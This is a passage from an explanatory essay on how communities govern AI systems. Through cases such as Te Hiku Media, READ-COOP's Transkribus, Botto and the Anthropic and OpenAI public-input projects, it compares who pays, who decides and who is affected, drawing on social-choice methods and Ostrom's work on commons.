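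Te Hiku's approach has limits. Speakers could refuse to take part, but removing one voice from a trained model is much harder than deleting a recording. The licence also binds only people who ask Te Hiku for its data. OpenAI trained its speech recogniser, Whisper, on audio from the internet that included some Māori, and people at Te Hiku objected that a foreign company had done this without the community's permission.

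READ-COOP, a cooperative based in Austria, runs Transkribus, software that transcribes handwriting in historical documents. Transkribus began as an EU-funded research project, and in 2019 some of the people and institutions involved set up the cooperative to keep it going. Members include archives, libraries, universities and individual researchers. European cooperative law gives each member one vote by default, however many shares it holds. This rule is one way to settle in advance a dispute like the one between the town's large and small givers.

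Cooperative members typically vote on accounts and on who runs the organisation, so they direct the AI mostly through the people they appoint. They have more direct control over their own work, since an archive can train a model on its own transcriptions and decide whether to share the model without asking the other members. People can also pay to use Transkribus without joining, but these customers have no vote.

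The German artist Mario Klingemann and his collaborators launched Botto, an AI artist, in 2021. Each week, Botto generates images and shows a selection to people who hold its cryptocurrency token. They vote for their favourites, the winning image goes to auction, and the votes influence what Botto produces and selects later. Token holders who dislike the results can sell their tokens.

Botto's voters do make decisions, but those with more tokens have more votes. That rule would have favoured the town's 100 large givers. In 2022 Chainalysis, a company that analyses cryptocurrency transactions, examined ten large organisations governed by tokens and found that fewer than 1% of holders had 90% of the voting power. Botto wasn't necessarily as unequal as that, and inequality may not matter much for choosing pictures. But the richest users would control a health adviser run this way.

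### Which decisions did these communities reach?

Bachmann and colleagues propose a framework that matches each stage of AI development, from authorising a use to adjusting a finished system, with a type of collective decision that social choice theorists have studied.

A community can authorise an AI system, for example, by agreeing on a test it has to pass. Suppose five residents would allow the town's AI adviser at most 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 90% false alarms. The average is 31%, and the last resident could raise it to 33% by answering 100%. The median, or middle answer, is 20%, and stays there for any answer she gives above 20%. Bachmann and colleagues suggest using the median for such thresholds because it limits the influence of extreme and tactical answers.

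Other stages need other methods. To decide what mix of data to train on, people could each propose shares for different types of data, and a rule would combine their proposals. When people label data, the developer can take the most popular label if there is a right answer. If the label is a matter of opinion, such as whether a joke is offensive, the developer can instead keep the distribution of answers, so that disagreement isn't treated as error. Choosing a model architecture is like an election with one winner, perhaps after the public has ruled out options that use too much energy.

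Writing a constitution resembles electing a committee, with principles as the candidates. Bachmann and colleagues criticise Collective Constitutional AI for offering no formal guarantees and not using established results about such elections. Those results could help make the selection proportional. The smaller opinion group had about 35% of the people in the raw data, so a proportional method might have let it choose about 33 of the 95 ideas. Collective Constitutional AI instead excluded principles that either group disliked.

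Proportionality may not have been better. Unlike a parliament, which can contain members who disagree, a model trained on both "put the common good first" and "put individual liberty first" has to respond in some way when they conflict. If both are left out, the developer's other choices or the model itself will settle the conflict without any vote. Huang and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with the principles they included, since participants never said which should take priority.

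Bachmann and colleagues also suggest ways to test a finished system. One is to compare its responses with those it would give if it ignored everyone's input. If people generally prefer the responses that ignore their input, the process has failed. Another is to check whether anyone gets a worse result by taking part than by staying away. A third is to check whether the same people keep losing across many decisions over time. Equal treatment is not a sufficient test, because a system that ignored everyone equally would pass it.

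The Public and Standard models would have been ideal for the first of these tests. Anthropic could have shown the 1,002 participants unlabeled responses from both and asked which they preferred.

The two company projects involved participants only in alignment, the stage of the framework at which developers shape a model's values. Participants didn't decide what data the models learned from, whether Anthropic or OpenAI should build them, or when they were ready for release. Te Hiku controlled the data and decided which outside uses to authorise. READ-COOP's members can in principle influence most stages through the organisation they own. Botto's token holders choose among outputs and provide feedback for later ones. Ownership gave communities a say in more stages, but their systems were much smaller and more specialised.

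### AI as a commons

Some people would like communities to own general-purpose AI too, or at least to govern it as a *commons*, a resource that its users manage together. One argument is that the public helped make it. Huang and colleagues point out that language models learn from text by vast numbers of people who have no meaningful say in the result. Bachmann and colleagues think those people should decide together which kinds of data developers may use, as well as deciding individually whether to provide their own.

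The political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed in *Governing the Commons* (1990) that communities can manage shared resources for centuries without selling them or handing them to the state. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 allowed villagers to graze only as many cows on the common pasture as they could feed over the winter. The successful communities in Ostrom's study generally had clear boundaries, let most people affected by the rules help change them, and watched for violations.

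AI fits this model only partly. Heavy use doesn't wear out an AI system as it does a pasture, because the system can be copied, but computing time, money and volunteers' patience can run out. It is also harder to define who belongs to the community. Everyone in Törbel knew who lived there, while the people who wrote a language model's training data are scattered around the world and mostly don't know that they contributed. They also didn't write that text in order to build an AI, so their contribution is even weaker evidence of a shared will than the town's $20 gifts.

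Cost is the most obvious objection. The town's $100,000 wouldn't pay for training a leading model, and even OpenAI's founders, who had far more than that in donations, decided they needed investors. But many developers let anyone download their models, and a commons could begin with one of those. The community could then keep its version even if the developer changed its policy.

Another difficulty is that training a model takes expertise. Anthropic's researchers doubt that they could have trained their public model without working closely with the method's inventors. Early versions of the model replied to "hey" by apologising for previous harmful responses, and the researchers fixed this by changing how much weight the training gave to harmlessness. No ballot would have included that choice, although it affected the model's behaviour more than many of the principles did. A community can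 hire experts, as READ-COOP does, but it needs a way to tell when they are presenting a preference as a technical necessity. Bachmann and colleagues warn that developers can easily use technical requirements as an excuse to disregard the public.

Most people don't want to spend their free time governing software. Participants in the 2023 project took part because a survey company recruited them, and they had to cast 30 votes before they could propose anything. In a voluntary commons, the regular participants may be enthusiasts, lonely people and people with something to sell. This is a serious problem for a system that everyone in town depends on, but less so for Transkribus, where an archive that skips a meeting can still train its own model.

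The commons therefore looks most promising where a community has material that outside companies lack, such as recordings of its language or thousands of pages of transcribed letters, and where members mostly use the system for their own purposes. General-purpose AI meets neither condition, so public control over models that somebody else owns may be a more realistic goal.

### Who pays, who decides and who is affected

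| Case | Who paid | Who decided | Did it bind the developer? | Could people leave or refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | Mainly Anthropic | Participants voted, and researchers selected and reworded | No; Anthropic adopted one principle | Participants could decline, and Claude's users can switch products |
| OpenAI's collective alignment | OpenAI | Participants ranked responses, and staff decided on the rules | No | Participants could decline, and users can change some defaults |
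| Te Hiku Media | Speakers gave recordings, with public funding for later work | Te Hiku, as guardian | Te Hiku is the developer, and its licence binds outside users of the data | Speakers could decline to record |
| READ-COOP | The EU at first, then members and customers | Members, with one vote each by default | Yes, through the cooperative's rules | Members can leave, and customers can stop paying |
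| Botto | Buyers of tokens and art | Token holders, in proportion to tokens | Yes, for which images it sells | Holders can sell |

None of these cases had the same people paying, deciding and living with the results. READ-COOP comes closest, because an archive can be an owner, a voter and a user, but many users have no vote, and neither do the families whose letters the software transcribes.

The cases give mixed support to the idea that a contribution expresses a will. Te Hiku's speakers recorded their voices for a clear purpose close to their lives, so it is reasonable to think they wanted it to succeed. Someone who buys a Botto token may love the pictures or only hope the price goes up. Participants in the two company projects contributed opinions and no money, and we know much more about what they wanted from the AI than about what most donors wanted.

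Two opinion groups that differed on liberty and the common good still agreed on 95 ideas about how a chatbot should behave. By the stricter accounts of group agency, however, this agreement was not a group's will, because the participants never met, made no commitment to one another and had no way to act together. Te Hiku and READ-COOP are better candidates for having a will of their own, because they are organisations that can make decisions and keep to them, though that will is partly the will of whoever runs them.

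None of the projects did much to inform participants. Anthropic selected people who already knew something about AI, and OpenAI asked for reactions to examples. Huang and colleagues now recommend showing participants how models behave and letting them deliberate, which would have shown whether they still agreed after discussing the issues.

The cases provide the least evidence about authority. Members of a cooperative are bound mainly by their individual consent, since they joined and accepted its rules. The 1,002 Americans did not bind anyone. The cases also provide little evidence about authority over outsiders, because people with binding votes had generally paid to take part, while those whom researchers chose to represent the public had only advisory votes.

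*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes combining collective choice with voluntary adoption by companies. The United States would select 100 citizens at random for two-year terms, brief them for three months, and have them choose three AI constitutions. Candidate constitutions could come from AI companies, research organisations or members of the public who gathered at least 100,000 signatures. Companies could ignore the chosen constitutions but would lose access to federal contracts that required one.

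This council would have real power, its members wouldn't have to pay for that power, and they would know more than almost any voter in the cases above. But they could only choose from constitutions that others had written, and companies would have a large advantage in writing them. A patient in Brazil would be no better represented than before. The council would also decide only how a model should behave, after someone else had decided to build it.
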